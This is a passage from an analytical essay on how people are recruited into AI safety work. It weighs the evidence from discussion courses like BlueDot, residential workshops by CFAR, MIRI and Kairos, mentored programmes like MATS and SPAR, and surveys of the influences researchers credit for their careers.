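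The course's teaching probably doesn't explain most of these careers. As the organisers admit, forty hours of reading and discussion can't teach machine learning to a student who knows none, so anyone who became a technical researcher must have learned the necessary skills elsewhere. The course could help such people decide on a career, show them which skills they lacked and introduce them to others at the same stage.

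BlueDot spent about £150,000 on the 342 students. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 who entered the field after applying, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 if the course did recruit them all. Even £7,500 is much less than a doctorate costs. But neither figure includes the participants' time, or the workshops and research programmes that some of them presumably attended afterwards.

The analysis lacks a comparison group like the one in McAdam's Freedom Summer study. BlueDot could have searched online in the same way for the 108 applicants it turned down in 2022. They would have been weaker candidates on average, so those who only just missed a place would be the most useful comparison. People who accepted an offer and then dropped out would also be useful to compare, but BlueDot had no reliable attendance records for that year.

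BlueDot also tried to check its selection after the March 2024 round by identifying participants whom facilitators had singled out and those who had missed at most one session. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that application scores were consistent with the facilitators' choices. But the staff thought facilitators' choices and attendance were both poor predictors of what people would later achieve, and they knew of impressive participants whom neither measure had identified.

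### One syllabus and its facilitators

A course that gives thousands of people the same readings may also give them the same blind spots. A participant in an early round raised this concern with Ngo when he published the 2021 outline. Before the course, the participant had assumed that any superintelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue a goal, because popular introductions assume it, but an essay on the original syllabus had shown that this was an open question. In the new outline, all the required readings for the second week assumed it. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and changed a reading to include the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's discussion of it.

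The exchange shows that a public syllabus is easy to correct if somebody notices the gap. This participant noticed it only because of an essay that later participants might not have read. Groups that had copied an older version would also have kept its mistakes until somebody updated the copy.

Other critics thought the approach suited people who were already sympathetic. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* presented a rival course by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The announcement called an existing resource the best conceptual overview available, but argued that most introductions expected readers to be unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human survival, which machine learning researchers might not be. Hendrycks's course focused on experiments and included lectures and assignments so that universities could teach it.

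BlueDot's later alignment syllabus also dropped agent foundations, the mathematical research associated with MIRI, which the 2021 course had included in its sixth week. This disappointed people who thought the field needed more of that work, and one of them considered starting a separate course with a second weekly meeting where participants could try out their own ideas.

The organisers replied to complaints of this kind that no syllabus could satisfy everybody, and that a published one gives critics something definite to disagree with. Before the course, each newcomer had pieced together their own picture of the field, which nobody else could examine. The organisers' reply is a good answer to researchers who know the subject well enough to object, but it helps beginners less, because they can't easily tell what a reading list has left out.

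The worry also has a social side. In July 2026 Ronny Fernandez helped run Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long residential programme for makers of online videos that MIRI partly funded. He told Transformer, in *Plz Don't Kill Us*, that organisers who don't try very hard to avoid creating an "indoctrination camp" will create one by accident. Participants in his programme might pretend to be pessimists to impress pessimistic mentors. A weekly video call puts much less pressure on people than a month in the same house, but BlueDot's participants also know that a good impression could lead to a job or a grant.

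A well-informed facilitator could raise objections that the readings omit, but one who took the course last year may know little beyond it. If five beginners agree on a mistaken interpretation of a paper, such a facilitator may well agree too. BlueDot Impact found it hard to screen for knowledge. Its *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* describes an application question that asked prospective facilitators how much of the course content they were "familiar with". The question confused everyone the staff interviewed and did little to identify people who knew too little, so they deleted it.

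BlueDot responded mainly by professionalising the job of leading discussions. Its Teaching Fellows work at least half-time and lead between five and ten courses each. BlueDot selects them by watching them lead a mock discussion, then trains them. This should produce people who are good at drawing out quiet participants and keeping a discussion on topic. It does not ensure that they know the research, although someone who has discussed the same papers with ten groups will have heard most of the common objections.

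### Courses without a group

In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #83*) announced a free introductory course on AI safety on Coursera, an online teaching platform. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and ways to govern it. The material is a shortened and updated version of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), which draws on engineering and economics as well as computer science and is also free online.

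There are also shorter courses of this kind. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's alignment team released *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, with 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises. BlueDot Impact offers *The Future of AI*, which takes 90 minutes and requires no technical background.

Anyone can take these self-paced courses at any time without applying, which matters when BlueDot turns away more than half of the applicants to its main course. A self-paced course can introduce the subject to a very large audience and perhaps convince some of it. But nobody notices when a student gives up, and a student who finds an argument unconvincing has nobody to discuss it with. From July to October 2024, the Center for AI Safety also ran its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024), in which participants studied the same textbook in groups that met every week.

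BlueDot Impact publishes its readings for anyone to use, so *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* explains why a person should apply instead of going through them alone. It cites access to a community of more than 8,000 people, grants for career changes, smaller grants for quick projects and individual advice. An online group can offer some of this to people who live far from any organisation in the field. One participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course* that they valued how the course moved from understanding the problem to asking what one could do about it.

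The discussion groups also let BlueDot look for talent. In 2025 it began running an incubator, a short programme in which participants meet in person to plan new organisations. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* says that most of the next group would come from *AGI Strategy*. Staff planned to compare the problem statements that course participants wrote, interview the people who wrote the best ones and then issue invitations. Someone who read the same material alone would not have submitted a problem statement for staff to consider.

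## What did workshops and mentored projects do that courses did not?

People who finish a discussion course usually know the main arguments and can name the leading organisations. They still have to decide whether to leave a degree or a job, and most of the people around them have never heard of the subject. A residential workshop lets them live for several days with people who have already made that decision. A mentored project lets them try the work under someone who does it for a living.

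### Four series of workshops

Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI, and several colleagues set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. Its standard workshop lasted about four days and turned ideas like those in the Sequences into exercises. In one exercise, goal factoring, a person lists everything she gets from an activity and then looks for another way to get each item. CFAR hoped that some of the people it trained would work on the world's most important problems, and in 2016 it decided to concentrate on AI risk.

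Benya Fallenstein, a doctoral student in Vienna, had already done some research with MIRI, which wanted to hire her. She couldn't bear the idea of leaving her doctorate, but couldn't say why. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a member of staff, worked out what bothered her, partly by goal factoring, and realised she could fix it. She took the job and became the lead researcher on one of MIRI's two research programmes. CFAR (2017) chose her case as an illustration, so it is presumably one of the clearest. Fallenstein already cared about AI safety and could do the work, so more reading would probably not have helped her.

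MIRI ran its own research workshops, including the one Nate Soares attended before it hired him. After an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, MIRI expected interest to grow. *An Astounding Year* (2015) announced six summer workshops to introduce researchers to MIRI's open problems, and a summer fellows programme that CFAR helped to run. The first fellows stayed for three weeks. In 2016, 14 fellows, ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors, stayed for 16 days. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) asked applicants to remain on site throughout and to have no large deadlines waiting at home.

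In 2018 CFAR and MIRI started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop series for programmers, mathematicians and others with strong technical skills. About half of each workshop taught rationality techniques, and the other half covered the alignment problem. Participants stayed at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. In *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI offered to pay all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world, and said it looked for participants in communities whose ways of thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as the community around functional programming, a mathematical style of writing software. MIRI ran eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020, but the last took place early that year, before the pandemic. In 2023 MIRI had no plans to hold more.

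The Global Challenges Project runs three-day workshops for students on the dangers of advanced AI and biotechnology. It advertised an early one, held in Berkeley over Thanksgiving, to students interested in effective altruism. It planned six for 2025, including two in Boston and two in Oxford (Global Challenges Project, 2024). *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, a listing for one of that year's Oxford events, gives the usual attendance as 20 to 35 and the price as $35, including meals and beds. Donors cover most of the cost, and Open Philanthropy gave the project $441,000 in 2024. Kairos, which supports campus AI safety groups, took over the project when its leaders left for other jobs.

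### A weekend, hour by hour

*Workshop Schedule* is a timetable for a similar weekend of the same length. A coach collects the participants at 1.30 on Friday afternoon. They have a late lunch, and after the opening session they spend an hour on very short presentations. They then do 45 minutes of "speed friending", which is a series of brief conversations with new people. They have 45 minutes for reflection before dinner at seven, and play games afterwards. The timetable lists no outside speakers on Friday, so the participants get to know one another before any experts arrive.

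On Saturday at 10.45, guests from five organisations, including a policy institute and Kairos, join participants in small groups. At noon participants have an hour of one-to-one conversations, then lunch and an hour's walk. A second round of small groups at three includes guests from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. After another hour of one-to-one conversations, a prominent guest gives a talk and takes questions. After dinner people give short talks on anything except work.

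Sunday has two more talks, 90 minutes of one-to-one conversations, and a session with guests mostly from funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed three times. The closing session ends at seven, but after dinner participants spend another hour and a half in Hamming circles, an exercise that CFAR used. The name comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who liked to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In a Hamming circle, a few people take turns describing the biggest problem in their own lives while the others help them think about it.

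The workshop timetable covers about 30 hours, including meals, and sets aside three and a half hours for one-on-one conversations. The 2021 version of AGI Safety Fundamentals gave participants at most twelve hours of calls over two months, and they shared nearly all of that time with several other people. At the workshop, a student can ask a researcher whether her mathematics is good enough, or ask a funder what kind of application it rejects. If she thinks of a better question later, she can ask it at dinner. On the third evening, participants do an exercise in which they describe the biggest problem in their lives, which few people would do on a first video call.

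In McAdam and Paulsen's account of the Mississippi volunteers, recruits talked over the decision with people whose opinions mattered to them. A three-day workshop temporarily changes who those people are. Afterwards the student goes back to her parents, supervisor and flatmates, so much of the workshop's lasting effect depends on whether the people she met there stay in touch.

### What the follow-up studies found

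CFAR tried harder than most organisers to find out what its workshops did. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared participants' survey answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their scores improved significantly on 13 of 24 measures. Satisfaction with work or study rose by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 64th percentile of the original group. Happiness rose by 0.19 standard deviations. Income and hours worked did not change, and the study was too small to detect most of the reasoning errors it tested for.

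The study had no control group. To create one, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Keys pointed out that people in their twenties do not generally become happier, and that their conscientiousness normally rises about an eighth as fast as it did among the participants. This is a reasonable defence, but people who sign up for four days of self-improvement aren't typical of their age group, and some would probably have changed anyway. The largest gain, 0.45, was in how people said they planned and finished projects. Keys admitted that the workshop might have taught them which answers sounded best. A randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 found gains in confidence and emotional stability, but it had few participants and tested many outcomes, so some of those gains may have been due to chance.

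Participants reported no significant change in their friendships or in how many people they could confide in. This doesn't fit well with the idea that workshops mainly help people form personal ties. But the questions covered friends of every kind, so the answers would show no change for someone who gained two friends in AI safety and lost touch with two from school.

CFAR then looked at the careers of the 894 people who had taken part in its programmes by June 2017. It counted 159 whose work or donations were doing substantially more good, or seemed likely to, partly because of CFAR. About half of the 894 had not answered the survey, so there may have been others. People who had been involved in EA or the rationalist community before their first workshop were more than twice as likely to be among the 159 as people who hadn't. By CFAR's own rough measure, the few programmes devoted to AI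 had about three times as much impact per participant as the standard workshop.

CFAR also interviewed some of the people it thought had achieved most. Interviewers asked what each person would have done without CFAR, because people being polite would say they'd have done something worthwhile anyway, but would say yes if asked whether CFAR had helped. CFAR wrote detailed profiles of 22 people, 12 of whom worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about AI risk before they attended, and for eight it was already a major interest. CFAR staff had also thought most of the 22 were especially promising when they arrived.

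| Programme | Usual length | Later work that the organisers linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| All CFAR programmes to June 2017 | Four days | 15 people had worked at or with MIRI; 19 had worked at other EA or AI organisations |
| MIRI summer fellows, 2015 | Three weeks | MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers |
| AIRCS, 2018 and 2019 | Four to five days | 12 people took jobs or internships in technical safety research; MIRI hired six |

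The rows overlap because CFAR helped run all three. The 2015 hires come from MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The AIRCS figures come from CFAR (2019), which judged that the workshop had helped cause nine of the 12 outcomes. MIRI (2018) introduced a new staff member, an engineer named Ben, who had first come as a workshop participant.

CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading organisations and found that 38 had attended a workshop of some sort. It thought workshops had played a part in the careers of at least 15 of them. It made no such claim for the other 23, who may have attended because they were already entering the field. Nobody compared the people CFAR admitted with similar people it turned away.

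What participants did after the workshop may matter more than the workshop itself. Of the 159, 35% had later volunteered for CFAR or attended one of its workshops for former participants, compared with 7% of the other survey respondents. And 29% said they had moved to the San Francisco area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. As CFAR acknowledged, the most enthusiastic people would be the most likely to do these things anyway. But if workshops do work, they probably do so partly by leading people to move somewhere they meet other members every week.

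In 2026 Kairos judged short, in-person workshops to be the best method it knew for moving people who had already encountered AI safety into full-time work. MIRI (2019) had called its AIRCS workshops the best way it knew to set talented people on a useful path. Both organisations were praising their own workshops, and Kairos did so in an announcement that it was hiring people to run more. Still, its claim fits McAdam's finding about Freedom Summer that ties to other participants mattered among people who were already sympathetic and faced a demanding step.

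Kairos expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. It is building a separate team to run more, including some for mid-career people and some for those interested in biosecurity, partly because it now thinks the field is shorter of generalists, who can start and manage projects, than of researchers. Someone who wants to run an organisation gains more from a weekend of meeting people who fund and lead them than from a research placement.

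### Apprenticeships of a few months

In Mullins's model, learning to do research takes an apprenticeship, and a course or a weekend event isn't enough. Few professors could offer apprenticeships in AI safety, so organisers persuaded researchers at companies, nonprofits and universities to supervise newcomers for a few months at a time.

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, suits people who want to test whether research is for them. In the early camps, participants joined a small team with a research question, prepared online, and then spent about ten days together in person. Later camps have run mostly online under more experienced project leaders. A camp produces a small piece of research and some evidence, for the participant and others, of whether the participant enjoys the work and finishes it.

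MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is closer to a laboratory. It grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which Stanford's student organisers had helped to create. In summer 2023 it had 15 mentors for 60 scholars, who received three months of mentoring, housing and funding. On average, scholars rated their mentors 8 out of 10 and their own improvement in technical research skills 7.2 (MATS 2023). People tend to rate a programme generously when it has just given them free housing and expert attention, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much they learned. The scholars' projects are better evidence because employers can read them, much as MIRI read Soares's textbook reviews.

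SPAR, which Kairos runs, does something similar remotely and part-time, so students can take part without leaving their universities or moving to an expensive city. It is now the largest such programme in the field. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees in its latest round, more than eight times as many as MATS had in its 2023 group. At that size, SPAR has to use some mentors who are new to supervising. Kairos plans to hire research managers to help them and to stop restricting spending on computing for each project.

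Like a doctorate, these programmes let a newcomer learn from one person's judgement, but they leave out most of the rest. Three months is too short to finish most large projects or recover from a bad choice of topic, and the newcomer gets no degree that employers outside the field will recognise. Their great advantage is speed. A mentor who works at a safety organisation can also tell colleagues what the newcomer is like to work with, and that reference may count for more there than a transcript. A mentored project is therefore partly a long job interview in which applicants can show what they can do.

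Announcing Kairos's takeover of the Global Challenges Project, Topaz said its workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR, even though SPAR's mentoring is remote and the workshops house 30 people for a weekend. Topaz also put the two programs' effects on participants "within an order of magnitude" of each other, so a workshop could do anywhere from a tenth as much good as a mentored project to ten times as much.

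### A month at Lighthaven

In July 2026 nearly 60 online video makers, many of them beginners, moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that serves as the rationalist community's conference centre. They were there for Plz Don't Kill Us, the programme whose organiser worried about accidentally creating an indoctrination camp. They lived rent-free, but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11.59 p.m. each day or leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not carelessly misleading or needlessly cruel.

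Fernandez and his fellow organiser, the writer Aella, hoped that people who were good at attracting an audience and people who knew about AI would learn from each other by living together. Yudkowsky and other visitors came to talk, but the organisers kept telling residents that they did not have to make videos about AI. They thought a creator would be more convincing if she kept her own subject and her followers' trust and mentioned AI only when she wanted to. They also told Transformer that, in the longer term, they wanted friends with large followings whom they could call on. The residency relied unusually heavily on personal ties to recruit people, since a resident could succeed by the organisers' standards without joining the field.

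Tyler Alterman, a resident who had worked in effective altruism in the 2010s, thought a famous singer who suddenly took up AI safety would alienate her fans. He said many effective altruists had buried their personalities under a cause, as he once had. He advised residents to concentrate on whatever they were passionate about.

### Pressure, invitations and friends who hire

A residential workshop can push people towards a conclusion, as Parker and Hackett's warning about close-knit groups suggests, because participants who disagree with the staff still have to share meals with them. The AIRCS staff took some precautions. In one session, Salamon asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. She also prefers to let people absorb the subject at their own pace, because some find it frightening.

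*AIRCS Workshop* is the most detailed account by a participant, a French computer scientist named Arthur who left unconvinced. MIRI invited him to the workshop while it was considering him for an internship. He asked several staff members why they put the chance of catastrophe above even 2%, and found their answers too optimistic about the pace of research. One told him that his questions showed he did not understand the risks. He also left without knowing what a person could do in practice to help. Still, he liked much of the week, especially the conversations about mathematics and programming.

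He had more trouble with being a guest and a candidate at once. The exercises asked participants to work on a personal problem, and his was that he needed a salary. Some sessions were circling, in which a group tries to describe what each person is feeling in the moment. He had to do this in front of people who might decide whether to hire him. He filled in a feedback form on the last day without knowing whether he had the job, and MIRI turned him down half a week later.

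Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, confirmed beneath the post that the workshop had decided the matter. He agreed that the situation was awkward, wished he knew how to handle it better, and said he tried to be as open with candidates as he could. Salamon wrote that the staff kept making small changes in response to such comments, and that some people took several workshops, months apart, before choosing a path. Another commenter under *AIRCS Workshop* thought the problem went well beyond MIRI, since people at rationalist and EA social events often have to ignore how much a conversation might affect their chances of a job. Because the field is so small, a friend who persuades someone to stay may well review their job application later.

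CFAR reformed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct after investigating its mistakes in dealing with a man in its community whom others had accused of abuse. It also planned an outside advisory board that would publish reports on its work. Such rules cover a programme's own activities better than events around it. During the month at Lighthaven, a party of deliberately unpleasant experiences included waterboarding for volunteers. Nobody was harmed, and the people who offered it were not residents, but Fernandez said the organisers learned of it only afterwards.

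Running workshops is also hard on staff. CFAR's staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019, five said burnout was a substantial reason. CFAR considered working in three-month sprints with a month's break between them. Kairos grew from three employees in January 2026 to 12 later that year, which should let it spread the work among more people, although it is also running more events.

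Some early workshops were open only to people the organisers already knew of or thought promising. Such people are more likely to do well, which makes the results look better, and this kind of selection favours people who already have connections. The Global Challenges Project publishes its deadlines and helps some students with travel, which makes it accessible to more people, though it still has to choose among applicants.

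Organisers used to recommend participants to one another mostly by word of mouth. Kairos is now testing Talent Commons, a shared database where organisations can share information about people who have taken part in their programmes or applied for jobs. Participants must consent, and they can read everything on their profiles, add to it or withdraw. The database could help someone who did well at one workshop but knows nobody at the organisations that are hiring. It could also spread a poor opinion that one organiser formed of her over a single weekend, so its value to newcomers will depend on whether they feel free to refuse to be included.

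## Which settings do people in AI safety say brought them in?

Organisers usually evaluate a course or workshop by checking which participants later got jobs in AI safety. Another approach is to ask people already in the field what led them there. This makes it easier to compare a workshop, whose organisers know who attended, with a blog, whose readers are mostly anonymous. But people tend to give different answers when asked where they first heard about the dangers of advanced AI and when asked what led them to change career.

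### Where they first heard about it

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey, and 217 did. Many worked on advanced AI, biosecurity or the growth of effective altruism, or were considering it, so the sample is broader than AI safety. Advisers in these fields had recommended them as people with especially valuable careers, and had become aware of most of them since 2017. The survey took about three hours, and each respondent could keep $200 or give it to charity.

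One question asked how respondents had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a phrase that also covered rationality and Bostrom's work on threats to human survival. Someone who read an article about malaria nets in 2013 and turned to AI in 2017 would have named the article. The median respondent was 20 when they first learned about these ideas. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy sorted the answers by hand. The most common answer, from about a quarter of respondents, was a friend, partner or relative.

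Rose credited a friend only if the friend was central to the story. If a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing, and the respondent loved it and moved on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. By a looser count, another person played some part in 36% of first contacts. That is well above the one in nine LessWrong users who named a friend in 2023, and well below the four in five converts in the old studies of religious and political movements. No individual introduced more than two of the 217, so the field's early growth did not depend on a few recruiters.

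Only about 4% of respondents first met the ideas in a university class, nearly always a philosophy class, and just one named a computer science class. For the people in this survey, computer science departments almost never served as recruiting grounds, at least at the first step, although Frickel and Gross's theory would predict that they did.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a survey that anyone in the EA movement can answer. It asks people where they first heard of EA, and they choose one answer from a list. In the *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey, 16.3% chose a personal contact and 12.8% chose 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation. In the *EA Survey 2022*, the figures were 22.6% and 13.5%, and another 13.1% chose a book, article or blog post.

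Among men, 18.4% had heard of EA through someone they knew, compared with 30.2% of other respondents. This may matter for AI safety, where men heavily outnumber women, because a movement that finds most of its newcomers through blogs and novels may be missing women who would have joined if a friend had asked them.

### What they credit for their careers

The 2023 survey that advocates of student groups often cite came from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. It covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and at research and policy organisations. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that funds courses, workshops and student groups, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The survey asked people to list, without prompting, the four influences most important to their current careers,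 and it accepted answers such as "my partner".

| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

University groups come first in the table, as the AI Safety Seeding Initiative says, but the table puts all the groups on one line and gives each author a separate line. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Alexander and the philosopher Toby Ord together received 101 mentions for their writing, more than the groups did. Some respondents will have named two of these authors, so writing may not have influenced more people. But the ranking depends on how the answers were sorted, and Bergal admits that the sorting was partly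 subjective.

The initiative also uses the result to argue for new AI safety groups, but the survey does not distinguish these from EA chapters. Most campus AI safety groups were about a year old in 2023, so most of the 82 people probably had an EA chapter in mind.

In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to write down anything since their early teens that had made them likely to do more good than siblings or classmates of similar ability and background, and then to choose the four most important influences. Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated how far each of 34 listed organisations, authors and meeting places had helped or hindered them.

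EA groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about ten had contradicted themselves by choosing something from the list over the things they had just called most important. Open Philanthropy suspected that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead. But a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten, so neither ranking is clearly right.

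When people answered from memory, about 40% of the credit that Rose could assign went to organisations, 30% to particular people they had talked to, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and online forums. The share for conversation fits McAdam's view that friends matter when someone has to act on a belief. But these categories overlap, since many people meet the friend who changes their mind at a group or a workshop.

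*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) found that university groups accounted for about two thirds of all the help respondents said they had received from local groups, or three quarters when answers from people with more promising careers were given more weight. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for about half. These four were older than most, and the advisers who chose the sample were probably more likely to notice their members. A fair number of the people who credited a group had also founded or run it. Organising a group is a different kind of influence from attending one, and may well change a student's career more, as it seems to have done for Jeyapragasan at Stanford.

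Respondents to the EA Surveys could choose several things that had been important for getting them involved in EA. In 2020, 50.7% chose 80,000 Hours. In 2022, 58.0% chose it, and 44.0% chose personal contact with other effective altruists.

| Survey | Who answered | Where they first heard | What mattered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 invited people, many working on AI or biosecurity | Personal contact, about 25% | From memory: EA groups and 80,000 Hours |
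| EA Survey, 2020 | Anyone in the EA movement | Personal contact, 16.3% | 80,000 Hours, 50.7% |
| EA Survey, 2022 | Anyone in the EA movement | Personal contact, 22.6% | 80,000 Hours, 58.0% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | 329 people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to | No result published | University groups, 25% |

The EA Survey results seem to reverse what research on protest would predict, which is that strangers to a cause find it by themselves and friends get them to commit. In the surveys, friends are the top answer for how people first found EA, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, is the top answer for what got them involved. However, getting involved in EA may mean no more than donating or attending meetings, which is a much smaller step than leaving a degree. 80,000 Hours also advises people individually, so some of those who chose it may have been thinking of a conversation.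 The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, because people could choose only one answer to the first question but several to the second.

### The order of events in individual lives

Nonlinear interviewed eleven researchers in 2022 for *How to become an AI safety researcher*. Three named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a major reason for working on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours. All eleven knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationalist community, and many had attended a beginners' programme at a research institute.

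Alex Turner read the Harry Potter novel in 2016, then *Superintelligence* in 2017, which convinced him that the problem was serious. He was doing a doctorate on something else at the time. He taught himself mathematics from MIRI's reading list, sought out researchers, and got an internship at a Berkeley centre for AI safety in 2018. After that he changed his topic and supervisor. A long article on the blog Wait But Why convinced another interviewee, Ondrej Bajgar, that AI was important. He went to work on machine learning at IBM, and began to worry about safety only after going to the field's big conferences and seeing how quickly it was moving.

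Bergal collected similar stories from people whose work she admires. Somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He chose his degrees to prepare for AI safety, but started doing research on it only in 2022, with a grant. In 2023 he paused his doctorate to take part in MATS, and then founded Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception. In a survey, he would presumably name the book as his first exposure to AI safety, but he might name the grant or MATS as what changed his career.

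A Harvard student named Adam had believed since childhood that superintelligent machines would be frightening, but didn't expect anyone to build them in his lifetime. He joined the campus reading group and made most of his close friends there. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research organisation Redwood. He applied to MATS, worked at Redwood during the programme and took time off from his degree to stay.

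In many of these accounts, people get the idea early, from reading or a friend, and move into the work after meeting researchers. Bergal speculates that in-person programmes make a change of career seem like a real possibility to people who had only thought about the subject in the abstract. This is plausible, and it matches what organisers of residential workshops believe. But Nonlinear warned about survivorship bias, and neither set of interviews includes anyone who read the same book and went to the same retreat but chose a different career. Bergal also chose her examples for an article encouraging more people to do this kind of recruitment.

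### Where the survey went

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women nine to one. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, describes the respondents' personalities, politics and opinions, but not how they entered the field.

Even if they had asked, the answers would have been hard to interpret, because they found nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong. Alignment researchers who never read LessWrong would mostly have missed the survey, so the site would have looked more important than it is.

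The 61 respondents to the other survey had all taken AGI Safety Fundamentals. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports what they planned to do afterwards. Most wanted a job, an internship or a fellowship, and only two intended to look for funding. We can learn little from these plans about how they came to take the course. The same analysis covers a questionnaire from early 2021 by AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers. Based on when the answers arrived, one of its organisers estimated that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. With so many of his viewers responding, a question about influences would no doubt have placed Miles near the top.

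### Kairos's eighty placements

Kairos counted around 80 past participants who now had full-time jobs in AI safety. An AI agent searched for participants by name, and staff checked each person it found, keeping only those at organisations they considered committed to AI safety. The method is sensible but probably produces an undercount, because the agent would miss anyone with little presence online.

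Kairos did not publish how many participants the agent searched for, so the 80 cannot be turned into a rate. A rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the applicant pool is changing so fast. SPAR, Kairos's mentoring programme, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. With more strong applicants to choose from, SPAR could place a larger share of its participants in jobs without teaching them any better.

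Kairos's estimate that people now begin doing useful work within five to nine months has a similar problem. It covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, which may mean the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30% in the programme for student organisers. Kairos was also founded only in 2024. Of the people who joined a programme this spring, only the quickest could have found jobs by autumn, so an average taken now is too short because it leaves out those who will take longer or never find one.

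Rose noticed a much longer delay in the 2020 survey, in which people typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after they first heard of the ideas. The two estimates start from different points, since many of Kairos's participants had known about AI risk for years before they applied. The field may also have sped up. Kairos reports more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, and there are many more jobs for them than in 2020.

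### The people who left and the people who paid

Almost everyone in these surveys had stayed involved, and Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". Someone who left because a chapter's organisers bored or alarmed them would never have been invited to take part. A setting that attracted ten researchers and drove away a hundred other people would therefore look as good as one that attracted ten and drove away nobody. Respondents could report harm in Open Philanthropy's questionnaire and reported little, but the people harmed most are the least likely to have been surveyed. Those who did respond were more often negative about rationalist organisations and writing than about the rest.

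Several settings can also help bring in the same person. Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, read the Harry Potter novel and LessWrong at school, co-organised an EA chapter during his physics doctorate, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, joined the MATS pilot and attended a workshop in Berkeley where he met many future colleagues. If each organisation counted him as a success, the field would appear to have gained five people. Asking people for their top four influences also counts them more than once, so the percentages add up to far more than 100%.

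Most of the surveyors also have a stake in the answers. Open Philanthropy ran its 2020 survey to find out which of its grants had worked. It took advice on the questionnaire from leaders of organisations listed in it, and relied partly on advisers who worked at such organisations to choose respondents. The answers weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which paid many of the field's salaries. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents were given the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered from memory. Rose advised readers to ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

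OpenAI also ranked well in 2020, particularly when answers from people with more promising careers counted for more. Its employees tended to say that their employer had increased the good they could do, and their answers received high weights. The weights reflected the advisers' opinions about whose careers were valuable, and many people in AI safety would now disagree with the advisers about OpenAI's employees.

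In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named at least one programme that Bergal's team funded among their four influences. This is strong evidence that these programmes influenced most respondents. But the team funds most of the large programmes, including 80,000 Hours, MATS, BlueDot and many university groups, so anyone who named a programme was likely to name one it funded. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide for people considering this work, cites the result as evidence that recruitment succeeds, and 80,000 Hours itself was second on the list. The answers may still be accurate, and a funder that wants to spend its money well has reason to ask honestly, but nobody without a stake has checked them.

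### Why equal counts can hide unequal rates

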